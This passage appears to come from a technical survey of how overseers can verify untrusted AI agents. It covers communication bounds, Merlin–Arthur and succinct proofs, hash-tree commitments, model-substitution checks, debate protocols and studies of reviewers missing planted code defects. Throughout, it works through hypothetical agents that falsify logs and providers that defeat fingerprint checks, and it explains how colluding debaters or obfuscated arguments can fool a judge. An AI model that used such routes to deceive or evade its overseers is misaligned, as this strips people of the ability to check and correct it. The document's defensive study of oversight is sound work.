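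When x and y are correlated, a small difference in definitions can require much more communication. Suppose the agent and the overseer hold nearly identical records of n bits, and the overseer wants to know whether the records differ in an odd number of the audited entries. If both know which entries are audited, one bit is enough. The agent reports whether its record has an odd number of 1s in those entries, as in the parity test for identical records.

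If their lists of audited entries differ slightly, the two definitions still usually give the same answer, because the records rarely differ in the disputed entries. But the agent's bit depends on what those entries contain, and the 1s in them are about as likely to reverse it as not. Ghazi and colleagues use such questions to prove that the parties may need on the order of √(δn) bits to do noticeably better than guessing, however many rounds they take. With a million entries and definitions that disagree a fifth of the time, that is several hundred bits instead of one, ignoring constant factors. Their general upper bound grows in proportion to the mutual information between x and y, and they leave open exactly how strong that dependence must be.

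Ghazi and colleagues prove that agreeing on a definition before discussing the case can take far more communication than sending the whole record. In their example, the outcome depends only on y, so the overseer could work it out without hearing from the agent. But to agree on a common function close to both of their definitions, the two parties must exchange a number of bits proportional to the number of values y can have, which is about a million for a 20-bit y. They need this many because their definitions are arbitrary tables with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Real definitions are usually written rules, which an overseer can send in full, but the two parties can still interpret a rule such as "cause no serious harm" differently in many cases.

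## Checking an agent that may lie about what it holds

The protocols above work only if both parties follow them. If only the agent has any record of the valve setting, an agent that chose 3 can answer every question as an honest agent at 0 would. The overseer then receives exactly the messages that such an honest agent would have sent, so any test that clears the honest agent also clears the liar. Asking more questions doesn't help, even if the overseer picks them at random. (This is a short derivation from the definition of a protocol, not a published theorem.)

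The lower bounds still hold when the agent may lie, but the protocols that match them no longer verify anything. An agent can send a false log of a million entries, using about as many bits as the exact bound requires, without giving the overseer any reliable information.

Lying is riskier if x also affects something else the overseer can observe. If the overseer read a level of 2 and then saw the reservoir overflow, the valve must have been at 2 or 3, so a report of 0 is false. The agent could still report 2 undetected when the setting was 3.

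Checking a claim about data that somebody has already fixed, such as whether a log on a trusted server contains a forbidden file, can take surprisingly little communication. But no protocol is enough to establish the data itself, such as what the agent did to the valve.

### Proofs from an untrusted helper

Suppose a trusted file server has logged which of n files the agent opened, and the overseer has a list of forbidden files. The agent knows both lists and wants to convince the server and the overseer that no file is on both. It has the same role as the engineer who sent certificates about the reservoir, except that it may lie. Khoshkhah and Theis (2017), in *On the Combinatorial Lower Bound for the Extension Complexity*, describe such a prover as honest when the claim is true and otherwise willing to send anything that might fool the other two. A sound certificate scheme already prevents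 the agent from fooling them, but a certificate that no file is on both lists takes one bit per file.

The proof can be much shorter if the server and the overseer use a randomised check and tolerate a small chance of error. In a Merlin–Arthur protocol, as Göös and colleagues define it, the helper sends a message that both parties see, and the parties then run a randomised protocol to check it. If the claim is true, some message makes them accept with probability at least 3/4, and if it is false, they reject every message with at least that probability. The total communication is the length of the helper's message plus the number of bits the parties exchange afterwards.

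Aaronson and Avi Wigderson found a Merlin–Arthur protocol for this problem that takes on the order of √n log n bits. It turns the two lists into polynomials:

1. The parties arrange the n files in a square with √n rows and √n columns. They choose a prime q between n and 2n and do all their arithmetic modulo q.
2. For each column, the server finds the lowest-degree polynomial that equals 1 at the row numbers of the files the agent opened and 0 at the other row numbers. The overseer does the same for the forbidden files. Each polynomial has degree at most √n − 1.
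3. The agent multiplies the two polynomials for each column and adds up the products. The total, S(x), has degree at most 2(√n − 1). At each row number, it equals the number of forbidden files the agent opened in that row. The agent sends the coefficients of S.
4. The server checks that the polynomial it received is 0 at every row number. The overseer then picks a random point r and sends it to the server, along with the values of the overseer's own polynomials at r. The server uses these to compute S(r) and compares it with the value of the agent's polynomial.

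If the agent sends a false polynomial, it can agree with S at no more than 2(√n − 1) points, so a random point will probably expose it. Here is a square of four files, with q = 7:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | opened | neither |
| Row 2 | forbidden | opened and forbidden |

The server's polynomials are 2 − x for column 1 and x − 1 for column 2. The overseer's are x − 1 for both, so S(x) = (2 − x)(x − 1) + (x − 1)(x − 1) = x − 1, which is 0 in row 1 and 1 in row 2, where the violation is. To hide the violation, the agent has to send a polynomial that is 0 in both rows, such as 2(2 − x)(x − 1). If the overseer picks r = 3, the server computes S(3) = 2, but the agent's polynomial gives −4, which is 3 modulo 7. This polynomial passes the check only if r is 1 or 5. The overseer must therefore choose r after receiving the polynomial, or at least keep r secret until then.

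With a million files, the agent sends 1,999 coefficients of 20 bits each and the overseer sends 1,001 numbers of the same length, for a total of about 60,000 bits. A lie passes with probability at most 0.2%. Without a helper, the best randomised protocol needs about 483,000 bits.

The grid can also be rectangular. *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P* (2017) gives a version in which the parties can choose the number of columns. With 100 columns of 10,000 files each, the overseer sends only about 2,000 bits, but the agent's proof grows to 400,000 bits and the error bound rises to 2%. This may suit an overseer with a slow connection and an agent with a fast one.

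Klauck proved in *Rectangle Size Bounds and Threshold Covers in Communication Complexity* that any Merlin–Arthur protocol for this problem needs at least on the order of √n bits. Suppose the helper's message has k bits and the check uses c bits. Repeating the check about k times makes the chance of accepting any particular false message much smaller than 1 in 2^k. There are only 2^k messages, so at least one must work for at least 1 in 2^k of the clean cases. With that message fixed, the repeated check is an ordinary protocol of about k × c bits, so one of its rectangles must consist almost entirely of clean cells and contain at least about a 2^(−kc) share of the probability. But in Razborov's distribution, such a rectangle contains only a share exponentially small in n, so k × c must be at least proportional to n. Therefore k + c is at least on the order of √n.

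*On The Hardness of Approximate and Exact (Bichromatic) Maximum Inner Product* (2018) narrows the remaining gap with a protocol that uses on the order of √(n log n log log n) bits. Even less communication is needed if the helper can also answer random challenges after its first message. Aaronson and Wigderson showed that one such answer reduces the total to the order of n^(1/3) log n bits, and that enough rounds reduce it to the order of log n × log log n. These reductions depend on the structure of the problem, since a counting argument shows that most yes/no questions about two n-bit records need on the order of n bits even with a Merlin–Arthur helper.

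### Commitments and hash trees

The server in the last example was honest, but an agent that keeps the log itself can answer each question from a different version of it. To prevent this, the overseer can ask for a commitment, a short string that ties the agent to one version.

Commitments usually rely on a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits. There are more possible logs than hashes, so some different logs must have the same hash. The scheme assumes that nobody can find two such logs, which are called a collision. The polynomial fingerprint for comparing two copies would not work here, because an agent that knew the random point could easily construct another log with the same value.

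A hash tree lets the agent prove one log entry without revealing the whole log, which a single hash of the log would require. The agent hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. It sends the root to the overseer as the commitment. If the overseer later asks for entry 3 of a four-entry log, the agent sends that entry, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The overseer hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4, combines that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and checks that the final result matches the root.

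A log of a million entries has 20 levels of pairs, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. To open one entry, the agent sends the entry and 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes. If the agent could open the same position to two different entries, the two calculations would start from different data and end at the same root. Two different inputs would have the same hash at some level, so the agent would have found a collision. The agent can add a random string to each entry before hashing it, so that the overseer can't identify the other entries by hashing guesses.

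### Short proofs about a whole record

An overseer who opens a few random entries in a log will probably miss a single forbidden entry among a million. A probabilistically checkable proof makes random checks effective. It is a longer version of an ordinary proof, written so that a checker who reads only a few random positions will probably reject any attempted proof of a false claim.

But the agent can't send the longer proof, because that would take more communication than the ordinary one. It also can't keep the proof and answer questions about individual positions. In *Computationally Sound Proofs*, Micali (2000) points out that a dishonest prover could then cheat with certainty by inventing each answer after hearing the question.

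Joe Kilian solved this problem in 1992 by combining such proofs with hash trees. *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The agent writes out the long proof and sends the root of its hash tree. The overseer replies with random bits that determine which positions to check. The agent reveals the proof's entries at those positions, and the overseer checks both the hashes and the answers. Computer scientists call this a succinct argument, "succinct" because it is short and "argument" because it is convincing only if the agent lacks the computing power to break the hash function.

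For example, the file server and the overseer could each publish the root of their own list, and the agent could prove that the lists with those roots share no file. Suppose the long proof has 2^30 positions and the overseer reads 100 of them. The agent then sends 3,000 hashes, or 96 kilobytes, which is hardly less than the 125 kilobytes needed to send the whole log of a million files. But a proof with 2^50 positions would need only 160 kilobytes, so the method is most useful for very large records and long computations.

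Micali removed the need for the overseer to reply. The agent hashes the root to determine which positions to open, and sends everything in one message. Klauck's lower bound doesn't apply to these proofs, because it assumes a helper with unlimited computing power. Proofs of false claims may exist, but the agent shouldn't be able to find one in any realistic amount of time. Micali proved this for an idealised random hash function, and conjectured that a real one could take its place.

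It is unclear how much security a real hash function provides, because the proven limit on cheating depends on what is assumed about the function. Suppose an agent can perform 2^80 steps, the hashes have 256 bits and the long proof has 2^30 positions. If the hash function behaves like a perfectly random one, the analysis that Chiesa and colleagues cite limits the agent's chance of cheating successfully to about 2^(−96), apart from constant factors and the long proof's own error. If they assume only that collisions are hard to find, their best bound for Kilian's protocol is about 1 in 4,000. This weaker bound comes from a proof that has to rerun the agent many times to reconstruct what it committed to, not from a known attack that succeeds that often.

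### Checking which AI model produced an answer

Companies that sell access to AI models can save money by secretly running a smaller or less precise model than the one a customer paid for. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check for this using short commitments. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes thousands of intermediate numbers for each one. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer and encodes their positions and values as a 258-byte polynomial. Storing all the last-layer numbers for those tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

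The customer, or someone acting for them, runs the promised model on the finished text and compares its numbers with the polynomial. This is faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The numbers won't match exactly, since different chips round differently, but large numbers are less affected than small ones. The check allows up to 38 mismatches among the 128 exponents, which give each number's rough size, and small differences in the remaining digits.

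Ong and colleagues found no false alarms and no missed substitutions in their tests. Across different chips and software, honest runs had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Secretly adding a short instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125. For a model with 13 billion parameters, checking took 81 milliseconds, compared with 803 seconds for a full cryptographic proof.

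Ong and colleagues say that the method may not reliably detect a switch to 8-bit arithmetic and that small changes to the prompt or the model are hard to detect. They did not test whether it detects compression of the model's working memory, which a provider might also use to cut costs. A provider can defeat the method completely by writing the text with a cheap model and then running the promised model once over the result to get the right numbers. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) conclude that such a fingerprint proves only that the promised model could process the text, not that it wrote it.

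Their alternative checks the choice of tokens. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, but if the provider and the checker use the same random seed, over 98% of the choices match. The provider sends only the text. With 300 tokens, the method distinguishes a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Subtle changes, such as a slight increase in randomness, are harder to detect when the provider and checker use different chips.

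Both methods require the checker to have a copy of the model, which companies often keep secret. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, use cryptographic proofs that don't require one. The provider divides the computation into chunks, commits to the numbers that pass between them, and then proves that randomly chosen chunks are correct. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the proof was 4.34 megabytes. It took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to check.

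That proof covered five of 163 chunks, three of them chosen at random from a pool of 161. If exactly one chunk in that pool was wrong, the chance of catching it was 3/161, about 2%. Catching it with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits. The committed data, unlike a probabilistically checkable proof, has no encoding that spreads one error over many positions.

The provider can also cheat if the commitment alone determines which chunks it must prove. It can keep changing the false numbers and committing again until the sample misses them. On a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore want an outside service to record one commitment for each request before anyone draws the sample. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), auditors pose as ordinary customers and reveal themselves only after they have the answer and the commitment, so the provider can't behave honestly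 just for them.

### Checking a program that an untrusted AI wrote

Another theorem concerns a person who asks an untrusted AI for a program f that should match a trusted but slow procedure g, such as careful human judgement. The person can test g before using the program but not afterwards. The program may fail on some dangerous input, and the person needs to flag that input without flagging more than 1% of inputs when the AI is honest and f is correct. The person can do this with probability above 98% if inputs have n bits for large enough n, and g belongs to a known family of procedures that run quickly and have n²-bit descriptions.

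The person runs g on n³ random inputs. Almost certainly, every procedure in the family that matches g on all of them also matches it on nearly all other inputs. The AI then proves how many procedures match g on the random inputs. For each new input, the AI must also prove that more than 99% of these procedures give the same answer as f. Otherwise, the person flags the input. If f is wrong on the dangerous input, almost all of these procedures disagree with f there, so the AI can't give the proof and the person flags the input.

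The theorem assumes that the dangerous input is random. An AI that could choose where its program fails might pick an input on which the remaining procedures are also wrong. The AI must also stay available to prove things while the program is in use, and it needs unlimited computing power. The proof guarantees the 1% limit only if n is at least 10,000. The person then has to test g a trillion times, and the AI has to count procedures in a family of up to 2^100,000,000. The result shows only that such a program can be checked in principle.

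### Establishing what happened

All these methods start from something the agent can't change, such as a server's log, a published model or answers from a trusted procedure. Committing to a record prevents the agent from changing it later, but doesn't make it true. An agent that set the valve to 3 can write 0 in its log, commit to the log, and open that entry correctly whenever the overseer asks.

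The same limit applies to the most elaborate proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for proving that an AI provider used the promised model and hidden instructions. The proof shows that the provider has a record of a suitable computation. It doesn't show which machine performed the computation or whether information from outside tools was true. If an AI agent receives a false valve reading, the proof can show only that the agent processed the reading as promised.

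To establish x, the overseer therefore needs a record made while x still leaves a trace, by something the agent doesn't control, such as a sensor on the valve or a server that logs each file as the agent opens it. The device can build a hash tree as events happen and send the overseer only the 32-byte root at the end of the day. The agent can then store the log instead of the device, because it can't change an entry without the overseer noticing. It can still delete entries or refuse to reveal them, so the overseer has to decide in advance how to treat missing entries.

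A partial record can also help an overseer detect false log entries. Suppose an independent device records a random 1% of the agent's actions, and the agent must commit to its full log before learning which ones. If the agent falsifies 300 entries, the chance that the device recorded none of the corresponding actions is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If it falsifies only one, the chance is 99%. The order matters here too, because an agent that knew which actions the device had recorded could falsify only the others.

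No device can record what the agent would have done under a different plan. A commitment made before the network update would fix the agent's baseline plan, but it wouldn't show that the agent would have followed that plan. If the agent is a program, the overseer can also require a commitment to its code, so that any later run without the tool uses the same program.

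## Two opposed agents and a judge who reads a few bits

A proof from a single untrusted agent has to rule out every lie the agent might tell. An overseer with two agents can instead set them against each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI systems and called it debate. The agents argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, decides between them. The agents may be far more capable than the judge, because the judge relies on each to expose the other's mistakes.

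Suppose a trusted file server has logged which of a million files an agent opened. The judge can look up any entry in the log or in the list of forbidden files, but has no time to read either in full. Alice and Bob have read both. Alice argues that the agent opened no forbidden files, and Bob argues that it opened at least one. Bob names a file, which takes 20 bits, and the judge looks up whether the agent opened it and whether it was forbidden. Bob wins if both are true, and otherwise Alice wins.

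The judge reads 22 bits and reaches the right verdict, as long as Bob names a violation whenever there is one. A certificate that no file is on both lists takes a million bits, but the judge can instead infer this from Bob's failure to name such a file.

### Counting what the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures a debate by how much the judge has to read. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, both know an n-bit input x. Alice argues that f(x) = 0 and Bob that f(x) = 1. They take turns writing bits for a fixed number of rounds. The judge then reads bits of the input or the transcript one at a time, choosing each based on those already read, and gives a verdict. The debate is valid if, on every input, the debater with the right answer can win no matter what the other writes.

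The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of bits, on the worst input, that lets a judge decide a valid debate. The length of the transcript doesn't count. (One sentence of the paper describes x as hidden from the debaters, but the definition lets their strategies depend on it, and the proofs need this.)

If f depends on all n input bits, the judge must read more than log₂ n bits. The rules of the debate fix which bit the judge reads first. The value of that bit determines which bit comes second, so there are at most two possibilities for the second bit, four for the third, and so on. Across all possible runs, a judge who reads q bits per run therefore reads from at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(q−1) = 2^q − 1 positions. If an input bit is not among them, changing it never changes a verdict, so the same debater can force a win either way, and f can't depend on that bit. The positions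 must therefore include all n input bits, so 2^q − 1 ≥ n, which implies q > log₂ n.

For a million input bits, the judge must therefore read at least 20. The two file lists together contain two million bits, so their judge must read at least 21. The debate above uses 22.

Letting the judge toss coins hardly reduces the number of bits the judge must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who may err a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. For each input bit, they take two inputs that differ only in that bit but have different answers. Alice writes what she would honestly write on the input where she is right, and Bob does the same for the input where he is right. The same transcript can then occur on both inputs, so the judge can tell the inputs apart only by reading the bit where they differ, and a judge who reads too few bits usually misses it.

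### Cross-examination

The file lists are easy to debate because one file is enough to decide the answer. For other questions, the debaters can argue about a computation. A circuit is a network of gates that each compute one bit from two others. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, and the judge checks only that gate. This method is called cross-examination.

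For example, suppose the valve was at 3 and the reservoir at 1, so the reservoir overflowed. In binary, the two numbers are 11 and 01. A circuit of five gates works out whether they add up to at least 4, and Alice, who argues that the reservoir stayed dry, has to falsify it somewhere:

| Gate | Value is 1 if | True value | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both last digits are 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | both first digits are 1 | 0 | 0 |
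| 3 | at least one first digit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | gates 1 and 3 are both 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | gate 2 or gate 4 is 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bob points to gate 4. The judge reads its number in three bits, then reads Alice's claims for gates 4, 1 and 3, and sees that they are inconsistent. If Alice had admitted that gate 5 was 1, Bob would have pointed there and won, because gate 5 gives the outcome. If Alice had been right, every gate would have passed the judge's check.

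The judge reads ⌈log₂ G⌉ + 3 bits, where G is the number of gates. Here that is six bits, more than the four bits in the two numbers combined. But for a circuit with a million gates, Alice has to write a million bits and Bob has to check them all, while the judge reads only 23.

In circuits with few layers, the debaters can avoid writing out every gate by walking back from the output towards the inputs. At a gate that is 1 only if both inputs are 1, Alice points to an input she says is 0. At a gate that is 1 if either input is 1, Bob points to an input he says is 1. The walk ends at a bit of x, which the judge looks up. In the example, Bob moves from gate 5 to gate 4, Alice to gate 3, and Bob to the first digit of the valve setting. That digit is 1, so Bob wins after the judge has read four bits.

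### What a short reading can settle

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that the questions for which the judge needs to read only on the order of log n bits are exactly those in a class called PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with memory that grows as a power of n, however long it takes. One example is which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. The suffix "/poly" means the computer may also use a sheet of hints. The sheet can be hard to prepare, but its length must grow only as a power of n, and it must be the same for all inputs of length n.

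A debate can settle such questions even though the judge reads only a few bits. For example, a program with 1,000 bits of memory might run for 2^1000 steps, far too many for Alice to write down. Instead, she states what the memory contained halfway through, and Bob says which half of the run contains an error. They repeat this within that half, and after 1,000 rounds a single step is left. The transcript is then about a million bits long. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had the judge process the whole transcript, but the debaters can debate that processing too. Alice writes the value of every gate in a circuit that would judge the transcript, and Bob points to one gate. If the circuit has four million gates, the judge reads 25 bits.

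In the other direction, a judge who reads at most a × log₂ n bits has fewer than n^a places to look. The debaters can skip any round the judge never looks at, so the debate's length is limited. A table of where the judge looks next fits on the sheet of hints. A computer can then find out who can force a win by trying every possible debate, reusing the same memory.

Most questions are outside this class. The rules for a judge who reads q bits take at most about (q + 3) × 2^q bits to write down, while there are 2^(2^100) yes/no questions about 100 bits, so for most of these questions the judge has to read at least 94 bits. (This count is a short derivation, not a theorem in the paper.) A judge can decide a question from a few bits only if the question has some structure, as the ones people ask usually do.

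The upper bound also connects judges to a central problem in computer science, showing that some specific function needs a large circuit. If a circuit with s gates computes the function, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits, so a proof that the judge needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits would show that every circuit for the function has at least 8n gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed this out in February 2026, when such a proof would have been a breakthrough. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) gives the best lower bounds at the time as about 5n gates for some restricted sets of gates and 3.1n when any two-input gate is allowed. In April, *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) still listed as open whether any explicit function needs more than a constant times n gates.

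*Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) reports that Weis has since settled that question by proving that a specific function in P needs at least on the order of n(log n)^η gates for some η above 0. Proving that the judge must read at least log₂ n + 6 bits would therefore no longer improve the best known lower bound on circuit size. To do that, the bound on the judge's reading would have to exceed log₂ n by more than about η log₂ log₂ n. The new theorem doesn't show that any judge has to read more, because a function can need a large circuit and still have a debate in which the judge reads few bits.

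A judge may also be limited in memory rather than reading time. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) studies a judge who reads the whole transcript once but can remember only a fixed number of bits and toss a fixed number of coins. The debaters simulate a simple machine that moves several reading heads over the input. One debater reports what every head reads, and the judge secretly follows a single head to check the reports. Repeating this check catches lies, and with four heads, 35 rounds keep the error below 1%. A suitable machine exists for every question in P.

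### Why the earlier lower bounds still hold

Without a judge, the overseer and the agent had to exchange 1,000,001 bits to be certain that no file was on both lists. The debate's 22 bits are consistent with this because they count only what the judge read. Alice and Bob already had both lists, which somebody had to send to them, and the judge could look up any entry on demand.

Now suppose that Alice is the agent and has only the log, while Bob has only the forbidden list. They could find the answer without a judge, by holding the debate and announcing each entry the judge would have looked up. That would be an ordinary protocol, so the transcript and the lookups must together come to at least 1,000,001 bits. (This argument and the two that follow are short derivations from the definitions.)

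A long transcript isn't enough either, because Alice may lie about the log and Bob can't tell where. Suppose m files are forbidden, the agent opened none of them, and the judge rules for Alice after looking up fewer than m of them in the log. Then the judge skipped at least one forbidden file. If the agent had opened only that file, Alice could have written the same messages, and Bob, who sees only those messages and his own list, would have replied the same way. The judge would still have ruled for Alice, but the ruling would have been wrong. The judge therefore has to look up all m files.

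For the agent that updated patient records while 250,000 patients had withdrawn consent, that means 250,000 lookups. A judge who is allowed to be wrong a third of the time still needs about 83,000 lookups on average. If Bob can read the log himself, the judge again needs only 22 bits.

Even if Bob knows what happened, the judge also needs some way to check the debaters' claims. Suppose both debaters saw the valve, but no sensor recorded it. Alice says it was at 0 and Bob says it was at 3. Whoever is lying can argue exactly as they would if their claim were true, so the judge sees the same debate whether the valve was at 0 or 3 and must be wrong in one of those cases.

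Debate therefore reduces how much the judge has to read but doesn't replace the independent record. The overseer has to give the opponent access to a log the agent doesn't control, and be able to check it too. The opponent also has to try to win. Two copies of the same AI system might not oppose each other as the theorem requires, and if Bob doesn't report a forbidden file, the judge will clear the agent.

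### Flaws that nobody can find

The theorems above assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. When they don't, an honest debater can lose to an argument that both sides know is wrong. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments, and called these obfuscated arguments.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large secret primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no published method can find them in a reasonable time if they are large enough. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob has to choose a range to dispute, and Alice divides that one into ten as well. He knows that at least one of her claims is false but can only guess which. If one claim in ten is false at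 every stage, he finds the flaw in a six-round debate about once in a million attempts.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by having Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob then points to a faulty step. If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater does on the order of T log T work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements the judge needs doesn't grow with T. In the prime example, however, Alice would have to show for each smaller number that it isn't a factor, and with large primes she could never finish.

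This guarantee holds only if the argument is short enough to write out and both debaters can see the input. The debaters must also accurately predict what people would say about each step, because a person judges only the disputed one.

People often disagree about such steps. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because she predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to three quarters.

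This works only if the conclusion is not too sensitive to the answers. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion must shift by at most Kε, and the judge then needs on the order of K² human answers. An average over many answers meets this condition with a small K, but whether an odd number of people said yes does not, because changing one answer reverses it. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million human answers about one disputed step, although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

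An AI system may also reach its answer by shortcuts that would take too long to justify. Suppose its argument uses 10,000 shortcuts, and each takes 10,000 human-checkable steps to explain. Explaining them all takes 100 million steps, but listing the shortcuts and explaining only the one Bob disputes takes 20,000. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this shorter procedure brings back the original problem, because Alice can rely on shortcuts whose correctness neither side can judge.

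The same article considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the example about primes, he could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors. She can't tell this number from the original kind, but Bob knows its factors. The test fails for some other problems, such as finding an input with a particular kind of hash, because creating a problem with a known answer is as hard as solving one.

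### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then chooses one smaller claim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. She gains if his later estimates show that he was wrong in the direction she named. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's later estimate.

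Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so he is off by only 10 percentage points, and if she does the same thing again, he will be off by about one. Alice can't profit from the false claim because she doesn't know which one it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average reward low unless her answers are usually right.

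Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims Alice makes in each round. This term is 128 for two claims and about 11 billion for ten, so Alice can make only a few claims per round. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the correct answers, which nobody has, so in practice training would have to find him.

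An honest Alice can win only if she knows whether each smaller claim that comes up is true and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most studies show this has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse it. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10, so Bob can give each step a 10% chance of being wrong and still consistently reject the conclusion.

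With d rounds, training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, compared with q^d if Bob guesses where the flaw is. For six rounds of ten claims each, that is about 4,000 debates instead of a million when ρ is 4. There is no saving for chains in which every step must hold, and Alice can lose such an argument even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical steps with a computer proof checker and reserving prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on several pieces of evidence. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and corrected the error.

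*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes every debate protocol so far as insufficient in some way. According to the list, most real computations probably have at least one unstable point, such as an early misreading of the question that spoils everything after it.

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate also concerns averages. It shows that training rewards an agent for being right on most questions, but does not show that the judge will reach the right verdict on any particular one. Cross-examination would be more useful to an overseer investigating a single accident, if the opponent can recompute what the agent did.

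## Human reviewers with a complete log of an agent's work

In a debate, an opponent points the judge to the few bits that matter. A person who reviews an AI agent's work alone has to find those bits in the full log. The log gives the overseer both the row and the column of the outcome table, so the overseer and the agent don't need to exchange any bits. The overseer can still reach the wrong answer, and recent experiments show how often.

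### Reviewing finished code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with an obvious defect for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. Code with an obvious defect failed automatic checks, while code with a silent defect passed them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They had all the code and the full requirements, and they could run the code on any input and ask the agent questions.

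They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate varied widely between tasks, but participants' confidence that their final code met the requirements did not:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed by | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
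| Report each machine's status | keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | keeps a person's first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | treats capitals as different letters | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants handed in faulty code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

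Each defect had a short certificate. For the bills, it was a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 for the same member. The total should be 0, but the faulty code gives 50. Anyone who sees this can confirm the defect in seconds. The hard part was thinking of the test. Participants went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often they only reran the example provided or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could expose the defect. Of these, they misread the evidence in five, noticed the defect but failed to fix it in four, and fixed it in 26. They also fixed two defects that they found in other ways.

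After seeing their results from the first round, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second, up from 28%. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but more of those checks tested something relevant. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

An obvious failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, and is a poor guide to how many errors reviewers miss in real projects.

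### The shortcuts experienced developers use

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used coding agents for professional work, 12 of them at one company. The developers put effort into planning tasks with the agent and reviewing the results, but rarely watched the agent while it worked. They found reviewing hard because there was so much code and they hadn't written it. Whenever the agent fixed a mistake, they had to review the code again in case it had changed something else.

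Many of the developers therefore took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd. When they didn't know a programming language or library, they tended to trust the agent. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if the agents agreed.

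The silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were designed to pass the tests, so a reviewer who relied on passing tests would have missed all of them. Agreement between two agents is useful only if they tend to make different mistakes. Still, the shortcuts are sometimes reasonable. Some developers let agents run freely on prototypes, where an error would matter less, but closely checked code for larger systems. Dhanorkar and colleagues recorded what developers said they did and did not measure how many errors the developers missed.

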